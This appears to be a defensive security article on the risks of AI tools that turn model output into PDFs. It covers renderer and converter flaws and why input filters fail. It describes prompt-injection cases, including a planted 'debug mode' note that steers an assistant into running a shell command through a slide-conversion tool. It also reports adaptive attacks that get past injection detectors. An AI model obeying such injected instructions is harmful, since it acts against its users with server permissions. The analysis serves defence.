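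OffSeq's *CVE-2026-49359* describes a related flaw in php-weasyprint, a PHP wrapper for WeasyPrint. If the value of the wrapper's attachment option looked like a URL, PHP downloaded it and embedded the result in the PDF. This could leak an internal web page, or a private file, because PHP's test for a URL also accepts addresses of local files. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

This flaw is narrower than the one in pdfmake, because the attacker has to influence the attachment option, not just the HTML. But restricting what WeasyPrint itself could fetch would not have helped, since the wrapper did the downloading. Snappy's maintainers had already fixed the same kind of mistake in their code, which php-weasyprint closely follows.

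### Thirteen vulnerabilities, or more, or fewer

PT Swarm's study covers the PHP libraries TCPDF, html2pdf, mPDF, snappy and Dompdf, the JavaScript library jsPDF, and the Java library OpenPDF. The researchers sorted their results into vulnerabilities, behaviours the maintainers intend, and risky configurations.

| Library | Vulnerabilities | Intended behaviours | Risky configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
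| html2pdf | 6 | – | – |
| TCPDF | 5 | – | – |
| jsPDF | 2 | – | – |
| mPDF | – | 4 | 2 |
| OpenPDF | – | 2 | – |
| snappy | – | 1 | 1 |
| Dompdf | – | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **6** |

Two of the html2pdf findings were gaps in a protection added after PT Swarm's first reports, when the maintainer let developers supply their own check for every address. html2pdf processed each image twice, first to position the line and then to draw the image. The first pass used the built-in check, which allowed any web address, so html2pdf had already sent the request by the time the developer's check ran. It didn't check the addresses of CSS backgrounds at all. Version 5.3.2 fixed both problems in April 2025.

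Another flaw in html2pdf let an attacker delete files. The library's element for digital certificates names a certificate file, and html2pdf checked whether that file existed. In versions of PHP before 8.0, running this check on a certain kind of archive made PHP rebuild program objects stored inside it. The researchers built an archive containing an object from TCPDF, which html2pdf uses internally. When PHP discarded the object, TCPDF's clean-up code deleted a file the researchers had chosen, and the server returned a normal PDF. An attacker would first have needed to upload the archive, perhaps disguised as a picture, and to know where the server had stored it.

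By default, a hostile page can embed only images in a PDF that mPDF generates, but if the developer allows file annotations, the page can attach any file that mPDF can read.

The total of 13 vulnerabilities is not a sound basis for ranking the libraries. Six of the 13 are blind SSRF in TCPDF and html2pdf. mPDF and OpenPDF send the same kind of request for the same kind of markup, but PT Swarm counted that behavior as intended because the maintainers say it is. TCPDF's developer also rejected the SSRF report as outside the library's scope, but PT Swarm still counted it as a vulnerability. The researchers wrote small test programs that gave these libraries untrusted HTML, and did not measure how many real applications do the same.

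### Is it the library's job?

Most of the maintainers say the application must supply HTML it can trust. PT Swarm reports that OpenPDF's security policy makes this the "sole responsibility of the application developer". snappy's and wkhtmltopdf's developers tell users to sanitise any external input, and fpdf2's documentation contains similar advice.

There is a good case for leaving it to the developer to restrict what these libraries fetch. Loading a logo from an address is a normal use of them, and a library cannot determine which addresses are legitimate, since the company's logo may well be on an internal server. The developer knows which addresses are legitimate and can also restrict the whole process from outside, which covers the decoders and wrappers too.

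The defaults weaken this position. Dompdf blocks remote resources and restricts access to local files unless the developer changes the settings, so a popular library can evidently ship with safe defaults. Developers who install a wrapper may never see the underlying renderer's warnings. Some developers who read the warnings and wrote a fetcher or a check as advised were still exposed because WeasyPrint or html2pdf bypassed it.

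An AI document tool cannot always meet the maintainers' condition. A fixed template with properly escaped slots meets it because the tool's developers wrote all the markup, but a tool that accepts a whole page from a model doesn't once the model has read the supplier's email. For that case, WeasyPrint's developers recommend a custom fetcher, a sandbox that limits which files the process can read, and a hard limit on its time and memory.

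## Command-line converters, LaTeX, Office and PostScript engines

Many document tools leave rendering to a converter such as wkhtmltopdf, Pandoc or LibreOffice. The tool itself is a thin wrapper, a few lines of code that save the input, start the converter and return the output file. It runs the converter with a command line, which consists of the program's name followed by its arguments (options and file names). If the chair supplier's text can influence those arguments, an attack may succeed before the converter reads the document.

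### Extra commands and extra options

Some wrappers build the whole command line as one string and pass it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell gives certain characters a special meaning, such as starting another command. In a command injection, an attacker puts those characters into a value, often a file name, and the shell runs the attacker's command as well as the converter.

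An argument injection starts only the converter, but passes it an option the developer never chose. This can be enough for an attack, because converters have options for reading local files, running scripts and saving output elsewhere.

Developers can prevent command injection by bypassing the shell and passing the operating system a list of separate arguments. A semicolon in a file name then has no special meaning. But most converters still treat any argument that begins with a dash as an option. MITRE's *CWE-88*, the entry for argument injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a file-listing program that accepts only names made of letters, digits and dashes. Someone who enters `-aR` passes the check and gets a listing of every subfolder.

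Argument lists, which MITRE rates as highly effective, would not have helped here because `-aR` was already a single argument. They stop a value containing a space from splitting into two. MITRE also suggests refusing names that start with a dash, or putting a double dash before the name, which marks the end of the options for `ls`. Either would work.

### A slide converter that ran commands

markdownify-mcp, the server that Snyk's test agent used to leak a private file, also has a tool that converts PowerPoint slides to simple text. The tool put the file path between double quotes in a string and gave the string to a shell. Double quotes keep a name with spaces in one piece, but a shell still runs a command embedded between them if the attacker uses the right notation.

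Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-36608 · Npm · Mcp-Markdownify-Server* (2025) reproduces a demonstration from the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2025-58358. In it, the user asks an assistant to read a text file. The file contains a note saying that the assistant is in debug mode and must convert a presentation, whose "path" contains a command. The note also asks the assistant not to remove any characters. When the model calls the slide tool with that path, the shell runs the command with the server's permissions, although the user never mentioned slides.

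The advisory recommended switching to a Node.js function that takes the arguments as a list, and GitLab gives 0.0.2 as the first fixed version. Passing the arguments as a list prevents an embedded command from running, but an attacker who controls the path can still choose which file the tool opens, and can perhaps pass the converter an option by starting the path with a dash.

Mature software has this problem too. Until November 2026, LibreOffice's Linux script for emailing documents let the shell interpret a document's file name, according to the project's *Security Advisories*.

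### A page that set the converter's options

pdfkit, the wrapper that takes wkhtmltopdf options from a page's meta tags, starts the converter in the recommended way, with a list and no shell. It was open to argument injection anyway (CVE-2025-26240), because it reads those tags on purpose and the attacker needs no special characters.

CSIRT.SK read the system file with an option for submitting form data, which sent the file to a web address. An attacker in the supplier's position would therefore not need to see the finished PDF. That need was the main obstacle to stealing cloud credentials with a frame.

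Explicitly blocking local files did not make a developer any safer. pdfkit collects the page's options first and then adds the developer's, so the developer's should take precedence. However, updating an existing entry in a Python dictionary doesn't change its position. A hostile page can list the developer's "disable" option first and the matching "enable" option second. The developer's setting then overwrites the first entry without moving it, and the "enable" option overrides it because it comes later on the command line.

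GitLab's *CVE-2025-26240* (2026) still listed no fix for pdfkit in July 2026. CSIRT.SK suggests saving the page to a file and calling pdfkit's `from_file` function, which ignores the tags.

PDF::WebKit, a Perl wrapper, has a similar feature and the same kind of flaw. Rothenberg (2026), in *CVE-2026-16770*, explains that the wrapper adds the page's options last, so they override the application's without any trick. It looks for the tags only if a recommended XML library is installed, so two servers running the same version may behave differently. The patch, unreleased when Rothenberg wrote in August, accepts only allowlisted options that affect appearance, checks their values, and lets the application override them. pdfkit could do the same and still let a page set its paper size.

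A file name can cause harm even when it doesn't add a command or an option. libreoffice-convert, a Node.js wrapper, saved the input in a temporary folder under a name the caller supplied. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54732* (2026) explains that a name that pointed outside that folder could put the document anywhere the process could write, including in the file that schedules commands on a Linux server. Version 1.8.2 fixed this.

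### LaTeX

LaTeX is the usual system for typesetting mathematics, and language models write it fluently, so it is an obvious input format for a tool that makes scientific reports. LaTeX is a collection of commands built on TeX, which is a programming language as well as a typesetting program, so a document can define new commands, store values, test conditions and repeat steps.

It can also open files. One command inserts a chapter from a separate file, and others read or write a file line by line. LaTeX itself depends on this to make the table of contents. It records the page number of each heading in an auxiliary file and reads the file back on the next run.

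By default, TeX Live, a widely used LaTeX distribution, lets a document write only in LaTeX's working folder and its subfolders, but lets it read any file that the user account can read. Hostile LaTeX can therefore print a server's configuration file in the PDF without exploiting any bug. An administrator can change a setting to restrict reading in the same way as writing.

Shell access has three settings. Full access lets a document run any command, which some packages need to call outside programs. Restricted access, the default in TeX Live, lets it run only a short list of helper programs, such as one that sorts an index. The third setting blocks all commands.

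The restricted mode is only as safe as the programs on that list. TeX Live's developers removed MetaPost, a drawing program, from the list because a document could use it to run any other command (CVE-2016-10243). The restricted mode also does not restrict which files a document can read.

Turning off shell access has not always been enough either. LuaTeX, a version of TeX with the Lua programming language built in, was meant to block commands in this mode, but documents could still use Lua's original function for starting programs. Compiling an untrusted file could therefore run an attacker's commands (CVE-2023-32700). Version 1.17.0 fixed this in 2023. It also removed default access to Lua's networking library, which had let documents send network requests.

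None of these settings prevents an endless loop. A one-line macro that calls itself can run forever, and TeX has no time limit, so the document tool has to impose one from outside the process.

### Pandoc

Pandoc converts between dozens of markup formats. It has no PDF renderer, so it usually makes PDFs by writing LaTeX and running a LaTeX program, though it can also call WeasyPrint or wkhtmltopdf. An attacker can use a malicious document to target either Pandoc or the program it starts.

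Pandoc's Markdown can contain raw HTML and raw LaTeX, which a developer who chose Markdown because it looks like plain text may not expect. Pandoc passes both unchanged into output of the same kind. If the PDF is produced through LaTeX, a LaTeX command in the supplier's delivery terms reaches the LaTeX program as a command, unless the developer has turned off the raw LaTeX extension. Several other input formats, including LaTeX and reStructuredText, have commands that include another file, and Pandoc itself follows them.

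Pandoc also fetches some resources while reading its input. In version 3.6.4, it requested the address given in an HTML frame and put the response in the output (CVE-2025-51591). The cloud security company Wiz reported in September 2025 that attackers had tried to use this flaw to reach the AWS metadata service. They failed because the servers allowed only the newer version of that service, which does not answer plain requests.

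Pandoc's developers regard this fetching as normal behaviour and direct users to the `--sandbox` option, which limits Pandoc's readers and writers to the files named on the command line. According to the manual, the option does not cover PDF production. This is a serious gap for a document tool, because the LaTeX program or HTML renderer that produces the PDF runs with its own access.

A 2023 flaw in Pandoc (CVE-2023-35936) let an attacker use a crafted image element to write a file anywhere the process had permission when Pandoc made a PDF. The first fix, in version 3.1.4, was incomplete, and version 3.1.6 corrected it.

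### LibreOffice

Document tools often run LibreOffice without a window to turn Word files into PDFs. In the chair example, the supplier might send the quote as a Word document, and the assistant might convert it so the manager can read all three quotes in one file. The supplier would then control the whole input file, not just some text in it.

An office file can refer to outside material much as a web page can. *Exploiting LibreOffice (CVE-2024-12425 and CVE-2024-12426)*, by the security company Codean Labs, describes two flaws. The first let a document send secrets to an attacker's server. LibreOffice loaded external images during conversion, and an image address could contain a placeholder that LibreOffice replaced with the value of an environment variable before requesting the address. Servers often keep passwords in such variables. The placeholder could also name a settings file, and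 LibreOffice parsed these files so loosely that it would look for an equals sign in almost any file, including a shell's command history. The second flaw let an embedded "font" write data chosen by the attacker to most places on the disk, as long as the file name ended in `.ttf`.

Version 24.8.4 appeared to fix both in December 2024. In September 2026 LibreOffice announced that the check on placeholders had missed another way of writing them, and in October it announced that the check had not covered every part of a document that could hold an address.

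Services built around LibreOffice inherit this behaviour. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-42591*, versions of the popular conversion service Gotenberg before 8.32.0 passed uploaded documents to LibreOffice without inspecting them, and LibreOffice automatically fetched content from the addresses inside them.

LibreOffice has security settings that control which macros (small programs stored in a document) may run. It did not apply those settings to macros in documents from Base, its database program, when the macros were attached to events such as opening the file, so just converting a crafted database document could run any command (CVE-2026-84443). Versions 26.2.7 and 26.8.2 apply the settings, according to the advisory of 16 November 2026.

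The number of file formats LibreOffice supports is also a problem. It can read PICT images from old Macintosh computers, drawings from CAD software, dBASE tables and the Korean word-processing format HWP, and in 2026 its developers fixed memory errors in the code for each of these. A company that converts only Word files still has most of this code installed, and a Word file can contain images in old formats.

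Before one of the November fixes, a crafted media file could make the component that plays video on Linux open a local file and draw its text into the preview image. LibreOffice then included that image in the exported PDF, so a text search of the PDF would not have found the leak.

LibreOffice published 46 security advisories between January and mid-November 2026, 24 of them on a single day, compared with six in all of 2025. Many of the 2026 advisories, including ten of the 24, credit Anthropic's Claude. The software probably did not get that much worse in a year, and most of the flaws in old formats had presumably been there for a long time.

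### PostScript and Ghostscript

PostScript is a language for describing printed pages, and most open-source software uses Ghostscript to interpret it. Developers may not know they have Ghostscript, because other programs call it. ImageMagick calls it for some formats, and Pillow did the same when WeasyPrint passed it an image.

PostScript is also a full programming language. Seebug's *CVE-2024-29510*, a copy of an article by Codean Labs, compares it to TeX but describes it as more general-purpose. PostScript programs can open files, and Ghostscript also lets them start other programs, because people once wrote conversion utilities this way. Most services now treat PostScript files as images.

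Ghostscript has a mode called SAFER, which has been the default since version 9.50. It blocks commands and restricts file access, but according to Ghostscript's documentation it otherwise leaves standard PostScript unchanged, so a document can still loop forever. On an ordinary Linux installation, a document can also use `/tmp`, as Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29511* notes. A document tool may well keep other customers' unfinished files there.

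Researchers have repeatedly found ways to escape Ghostscript's SAFER mode. Ormandy (2018) sent a security mailing list a file that escaped it when viewed, and asked "can we deprecate untrusted postscript". Ghostscript's developers later moved the file restrictions into the program's core so that they would apply to every file operation. Codean Labs' *CVE-2024-29510* (2024) describes a flaw in versions 9.50 to 10.03.0 that let attackers bypass the new restrictions and run code.

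A user can reach Ghostscript without uploading PostScript. Apache FOP is a Java program that turns XML into pages for printing, and some applications have it write PostScript, then use Ghostscript to make the PDF. PostScript puts text in parentheses, so FOP adds a backslash before any parenthesis that belongs to the text. FOP also splits long lines and marks each split with another backslash. Positive Technologies' *Apache FOP* (2026), reporting research by the security company Almond, describes a flaw that occurred when a line broke between the first backslash and its parenthesis. Ghostscript read the two backslashes as one literal backslash, so the parenthesis ended the text and Ghostscript ran the words after it as code.

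Almond used this to read files on the server. To run commands, it combined this with a second flaw, in how Ghostscript decoded certain characters. GCVE lists that flaw as the result of an incomplete earlier fix, and Ghostscript 10.05.0 corrected it. Until early 2026, ImageMagick had a simpler version of FOP's mistake, writing unescaped input into the header of PostScript files, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-21603 · Unknown · Ghostscript+1* (2026).

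SAFER restricts what a PostScript program may request, but it is unreliable once a bug lets the program overwrite Ghostscript's own memory. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* describes six such bugs. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found them, and the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed them and reported them in April 2026. A patch came out quickly, on 21 May. But by 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, though some of the reports may be false alarms. An operator who relies on updates alone will be running converters with known flaws.

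### Comparing the input languages

The table runs roughly from the least powerful input to the most powerful. It assumes default settings, except for any changes listed in the first column.

| Input | What a document can express | What the operator has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an escaped template slot | Words | Very long text |
| Markdown with raw HTML and LaTeX off | Headings, tables, links, images | Image addresses and decoders |
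| pdfmake's JSON | Layout, images, fonts, attachments | Every address and file it names |
| HTML and CSS in WeasyPrint | The same, with far more control over layout | Addresses, local files, layout that never finishes |
| HTML in Chromium or wkhtmltopdf | All that, plus JavaScript | Programs that build new requests as they run |
| Office files in LibreOffice | Formulas, linked data, macros | Linked files and addresses, macros that escape the settings, old parsers |
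| LaTeX | Programs that read and write files | File reads, endless loops, helper programs |
| PostScript in Ghostscript | Programs that read and write files | Endless loops, shared temporary files, and anything the process can do if SAFER fails |

A document in one of the simpler languages has to name the resources it uses, so a checker can, for example, list every address in pdfmake's JSON before rendering. A LaTeX or PostScript document can assemble a file name from pieces while it runs, so the name may not appear in the source. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will ever finish, and the same is true of whether it will open a particular file. A checker for LaTeX or PostScript therefore has to refuse some harmless documents or let some harmful ones through, so the operator has to limit the process while it runs.

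A format with little expressive power can still be dangerous. pdfmake's JSON has no loops or conditions, yet it could put cloud credentials in an attachment. A bug in a font decoder is dangerous in any format that lets a document supply its own font.

The chair comparison needs a heading, a table, some paragraphs and perhaps three logos. The company can still use LaTeX to lay it out if its own developers write the LaTeX and their code escapes the supplier's text before inserting it. The code has to escape all ten of LaTeX's special characters, so that a command hidden in the delivery terms appears on the page as a backslash followed by a word instead of running.

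## Why filtering the input does not secure the output

The company's code escapes the supplier's delivery terms only when it inserts them into the LaTeX file. A developer might prefer to check the supplier's email as it arrives, using an input filter. The filter uses either a list of forbidden patterns or a classifier, a model trained to recognise hidden instructions. It blocks or cleans suspicious text before the assistant reads it, and a single filter can serve every tool the assistant has.

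The argument against relying on such a filter has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether text is dangerous depends on the program that interprets it.
2. An input filter runs before the model transforms the text and before the application assembles the page.
3. The filter therefore cannot know what the renderer will receive, so text that passes the filter may still be dangerous to the renderer.

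### Testing the premises

The same character can mean different things in different programs, even in harmless text. Suppose a supplier describes a chair as "100% wool, 189 euros". In HTML, this appears as written. In LaTeX, a percent sign starts a comment, so unless it is escaped, the PDF would show only "100" and lose the price. In a web address, a percent sign introduces a coded character. A filter that removed every character with a special meaning in some program would ruin most price quotes.

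A filter can reasonably search for text that looks suspicious in any context, such as a hidden paragraph telling AI systems to ignore their instructions. But that paragraph is a threat to the model, not to the renderer, which processes it like any other text.

The second premise is true of most assistants. The model may translate the email, turn its price list into an HTML table, or decode something the supplier encoded. If the email gives the address of a logo in plain words, the image tag doesn't exist until the model writes it.

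Even a change of format can affect what a filter detects. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detection models on the same web pages as HTML, as Markdown and as an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers provide for screen readers. Every version contained the whole injection. Of the attacks that the open model GPT-OSS 20B detected in any format, it detected 18% in only one.

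An early check can be as good as a late one, for example when a form accepts a quote number, the code allows only digits, and nothing changes the value afterwards. The developer then knows where the value will go and what it should look like, which is rarely true of an email. Developers can also filter the model's output, which accounts for the model's changes, but the application may still add a title, a file name or a footer after the filter runs.

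### From query to PDF in Local Deep Research

The AI research assistant that omitted escaping from its PDF export (CVE-2026-43979) is called Local Deep Research. Its developers had already considered SSRF, and the program included a validator that refused internal addresses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2610* (2026) traces how a research query could get around it:

1. A logged-in user submits a query, and the program stores it unchanged in a database.
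2. When the research is complete, the user exports the report as a PDF. If the report has no title of its own, the program uses the query.
3. The export code converts the report from Markdown to HTML and puts the title between an opening and a closing title tag, without escaping it.
4. WeasyPrint parses the page. If the query contains a closing title tag, the title ends there, and WeasyPrint treats the rest of the query as markup.
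5. If that markup includes an image, WeasyPrint requests the image's address.

The validator could check only the addresses that the application passed to it. WeasyPrint sent its own requests and never called the validator.

A filter on the query could have searched for closing title tags, but it could also have blocked legitimate questions about HTML. Another weak point was the report's metadata, which the export code put into the page inside quotation marks. An attacker needed a quotation mark to break out of the quoted text, and many innocent queries contain one.

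The advisory rates the flaw 5.0 out of 10. Any logged-in user could exploit it, but each user has a separate encrypted database, so an attacker could not read other people's research this way. The demonstration uses an image to request cloud credentials, which on its own gives only blind SSRF. WeasyPrint can also attach a web response to a PDF, so different markup might have let an attacker read the credentials.

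### What each fix covers

The developers fixed the flaw in two stages. Version 1.5.0 escaped the title and metadata, in a change they merged on 29 March 2026. Version 1.6.0 included a change from 24 April that gave WeasyPrint a new fetch function. The function passes each address to the existing validator before fetching it, and refuses the metadata service, private networks, the server itself and anything that isn't an ordinary web address. If the function refuses an image, WeasyPrint leaves it out and finishes the PDF.

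Escaping did not protect the body of the report, which includes citations and any raw HTML in the Markdown. The converter passes that HTML through unchanged. The model writes the body after reading strangers' web pages, so an indirect prompt injection would most likely take effect there. The fetch function protects the body because it checks the request itself, whatever markup caused it.

The fetch function can't replace escaping, though, because injected markup can do harm without requesting an internal address. According to OSV, an attacker could forge the report's visible content with a style sheet or crash the export with broken markup.

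| Attack | Escaping the title and metadata | Checking each fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the query, with an internal address | Stops it | Stops it |
| The same image in the report's body | No effect | Stops it |
| Style sheet in the query, from a public server | Stops it | No effect |
| Image in the body, from the attacker's public server | No effect | No effect |

The last attack matters because a request for a public image can carry private data out in its address. The fetch function also passes approved addresses to WeasyPrint's standard fetcher, so an older version of WeasyPrint might follow a redirect from an approved address to an internal one.

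### A list of bad tags

Open WebUI's PDF export had a partial defence. The penetration tester who put an image in a chat title (CVE-2026-45347) also tried scripts, frames and embedded objects on version 0.5.4. These did not work, according to Corgea's *Open WebUI vulnerable to blind server side request forgery (SSRF)*, so the tester achieved only blind SSRF through the image.

Open WebUI used fpdf2, which supports only a small part of HTML, so the filtering may not have been deliberate. Either way, the result was a blocklist, which stops certain tags and lets everything else through. Images are easy to leave off such a list because many documents need them.

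Version 0.5.11 escaped the title and the other fields, so fpdf2 no longer found tags in them and the developers no longer had to decide which tags were dangerous. Chat messages can no longer supply their own HTML formatting, which is a small loss in an export of a conversation.

### A check that ran too early

In version 6.8.0 of TCPDF, one of the PHP libraries in PT Swarm's study, an attacker could put an image inside an SVG and give it a path containing `../`, which means "go up one folder". TCPDF checked for `../` at the wrong point in processing, so it followed the path out of the permitted folder and printed a private image in the PDF.

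On 26 January 2025, the developer released version 6.8.1, which rejected any path that contained `../`. But the function that made this check decoded the path a few lines later, turning codes such as `%2f` back into the characters they represent. PT Swarm replaced each slash with its code, so the path passed the check, the decoding step restored the `../` sequences, and the private image appeared in the PDF again. TCPDF's code for ordinary image tags had the same flaw.

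Version 6.9.1 fixed both on 3 April 2025. Its new check undoes some kinds of encoding and then looks for two dots in a row, with or without a slash. A more reliable approach is to decode the path completely, find the file it refers to, and check that the file is inside the permitted folder.

PT Swarm had to encode the slashes twice when it sent the markup in a web address, because the web server decoded them once before TCPDF received them. Whoever writes an early check has to predict every later change to the value. TCPDF's developer got this wrong with only a few lines of code between the check and the decoding. When the filter is on incoming email, a language model sits between the filter and the PDF generator, and its changes to the text are harder to predict.

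### Filters against attackers who adapt

Prompt-injection detectors look for text that tries to redirect the model. They often score very well on collections of known attacks, but a real attacker can try a message, see what happens and rewrite it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers of this kind. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Four were detectors, which the researchers attacked with an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the injections. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Participants in a competition of over 500 people found 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and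 colleagues had already bypassed all eight defences they tested more than half the time, earlier in 2025.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages. One claimed that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a tracking file. A detector strict enough to catch this would also block a lot of genuine email.

The automated search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. The company would not give the chair supplier that score. But only one of the four detectors, Model Armor, is proprietary, so a patient supplier could practice against a copy of one of the others.

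Chen and colleagues ran a newer test, published in October 2026, with injections mostly from real websites. They trained a small detector to screen pages before they reached an AI agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and used the agent's responses to improve the injection.

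| Result | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| The same, for attacks that change stored data or settings | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Agent completes its task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections but protected less well once the attacker rewrote the injections. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 used pages that the detector had passed. In most of those that changed data or settings, the agent also finished the user's task, so a manager who asked for the chair comparison would receive it as usual and have no reason to suspect an attack.

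The choice of model made more difference than the detector. With no detector, rewritten attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% against GPT-5.5, compared with at least 79% against the other five models. Chen and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks against GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the newest models they tested as detectors, and those might resist better.

Asking the assistant's own model to look for attacks is also unreliable. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it.

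An output check can work better than an input filter when the text to block is known exactly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a classifier failed in round 39. A simple rule that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions prevented all leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

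That perfect score is partly due to the test's design. The scoring program and the rule both searched for the secrets in their original form, so neither would have caught a secret that the model had spelled backwards. Most of the authors also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. The test still illustrates a real advantage of fixed rules, which is that an attacker's arguments cannot change how they work.

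### A miss rate of one per cent

Suppose a filter misses 1% of hostile messages, and the result of each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that the filter blocks all of n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%. It is about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300.

Real attempts are not independent. If the supplier sends the same email a hundred times to a filter that always gives the same answer, the last 99 copies do not raise the chance of success. But an attacker who learns from failures can succeed much more often than the formula suggests. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the original injections succeeded on 1.37% of tasks with the detector in place. Eight independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded on about 10% of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded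 on 60%.

The success rate reached 60% after eight attempts but only 84% after 64. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have reached almost 100% by then, so every rewrite evidently failed on some tasks. The formula is a useful warning about repeated attempts, but a company can't use it to predict how long a particular filter will hold.

### Escaping, sanitising and typed fields

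Developers can instead make the text safe at the point where a program interprets it. The right method depends on how much of the page the model needs to control.

Escaping suits text that should never act as markup, such as a supplier's name. It is simple, and the reader still sees exactly what the supplier wrote. The code has to escape for the format it is generating, since HTML escaping would not have protected the price of the wool chair in LaTeX. Escaping also can't make an address safe to fetch, because an escaped internal address still points to the same internal resource.

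Sanitising suits text that needs some formatting. A sanitiser parses the markup, keeps the elements and attributes on an allowlist, and discards the rest. For the chair comparison, the allowlist could include headings, paragraphs, tables and bold type, but not images, frames or styles. The model can then arrange the page fairly freely.

For filtering to work, the sanitiser and the renderer must interpret the markup the same way. WeasyPrint's trouble with old HTML attributes shows what a mismatch can let through. The sanitiser must also run last. If it runs before the Markdown conversion, or if the application adds an unescaped title afterwards, part of the page goes unchecked.

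With a structured document model, the AI model writes no markup at all. It fills in typed fields, and the developers' own code builds the page from them. Database programmers use a similar method, the parameterised query, in which the command is fixed and the values travel separately, so the database never reads a value as part of the command. A tool for comparing chair quotes might accept these fields for each supplier:

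| Field | What the tool accepts |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Plain text, up to 80 characters |
| Unit price | A number between 0 and 10,000 |
| Currency | One of three codes |
| Delivery time | A whole number of days |
| Delivery terms | Plain text, up to 1,000 characters |
| Logo | The identifier of an image the application has already approved |

Most of the supplier's opportunities disappear because a number cannot contain a tag and there is no field for a style sheet, an attachment or a web address. The two text fields still need escaping. The safest way is to use a library that builds the page as a tree of elements and escapes all text when it writes the HTML, so developers don't have to remember to do it.

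Restricting the model to structured output does not secure that output if the format has fields for addresses and attachments, as pdfmake's does. Type checks also don't verify that a value is true, so an instruction hidden in an email could still make the model enter a competitor's price as 900 instead of 190.

The other drawback is reduced flexibility. If the manager wants a chart, the developers must first add charts to the format. A small set of elements (headings, paragraphs, tables, charts drawn from numbers) would probably cover most business documents, and a company that produces the same few kinds of report has little reason to let a model write HTML.

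None of these methods suits a system like Anthropic's, where the model runs its own code and the sandbox must provide the protection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to execute a model's output automatically.

### Two entries on OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten main security risks in applications that use language models, and it lists prompt injection and improper output handling separately. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the second risk as failing to validate or clean a model's output before passing it to another program. It recommends treating the model like any other user, encoding its output for the destination, and using parameterised queries for databases.

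Hidden text that makes the model favour one supplier is prompt injection, even if the PDF is technically harmless. If the model simply copies a tag unchanged, the problem is one of output handling. OWASP lists exposure to indirect prompt injection among the conditions that make poor output handling more damaging.

The flaw in Local Deep Research's title was an ordinary web vulnerability. It fits neither entry well, because the query could go from the user to the page without passing through the model.

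OWASP's *LLM02* ranked output handling second in the first edition of the LLM Top 10, under the name "insecure output handling". It fell to fifth in 2025 and tenth in August 2026, the largest fall in that edition. OWASP also changed its ranking method in 2026. Practitioners' votes now count for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one-quarter, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a company that sells security testing. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

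A rank only compares a risk with the others on the list, so output handling's fall does not mean that unescaped output has become less dangerous. If output-handling incidents rose from 100 to 150 a year while incidents for each of five other risks rose from 80 to 200, output handling would fall five places despite a 50% increase. Invicti attributes the actual fall to the growing urgency of the other risks. The entry has also broadened to cover programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, much as an HTML-to-PDF renderer does.

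The incident data are also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP still ranks prompt injection first, although raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says few clear cases reach a public database because security teams work so hard to prevent it. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare or victims seldom reported them. Classification is also uncertain. The Local Deep Research advisory lists its flaw under two ordinary web weaknesses, so a researcher could easily count it under a different risk or leave it out.

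The list is a reasonable guide to what practitioners worry about. Direct tests, such as those Ananto and colleagues ran on MCP servers, are better evidence of how likely a particular document tool is to leave its output unescaped.

### What input filters still do well

Most injections on the web are not tailored to a particular assistant. The original injections that Chen and colleagues collected succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, and their detector cut that rate by about two-thirds. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tested, still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Detectors can also be cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their text detector at about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the leading general models.

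Input filters also address a problem that escaping cannot. If hidden text makes the model misreport a competitor's price, even a well-built document tool will print the wrong price. Blocking the email or warning the manager about it might prevent that. Limits on the size and type of incoming files are also useful because they don't depend on guessing what an attacker will write.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. The detector in the BrowseSafe++ test flagged 6.9% of clean pages. At that rate, a purchasing department that received 1,000 emails, one of them hostile, would get about 69 false alarms. A warning label or a request for human review may therefore work better than silent deletion.

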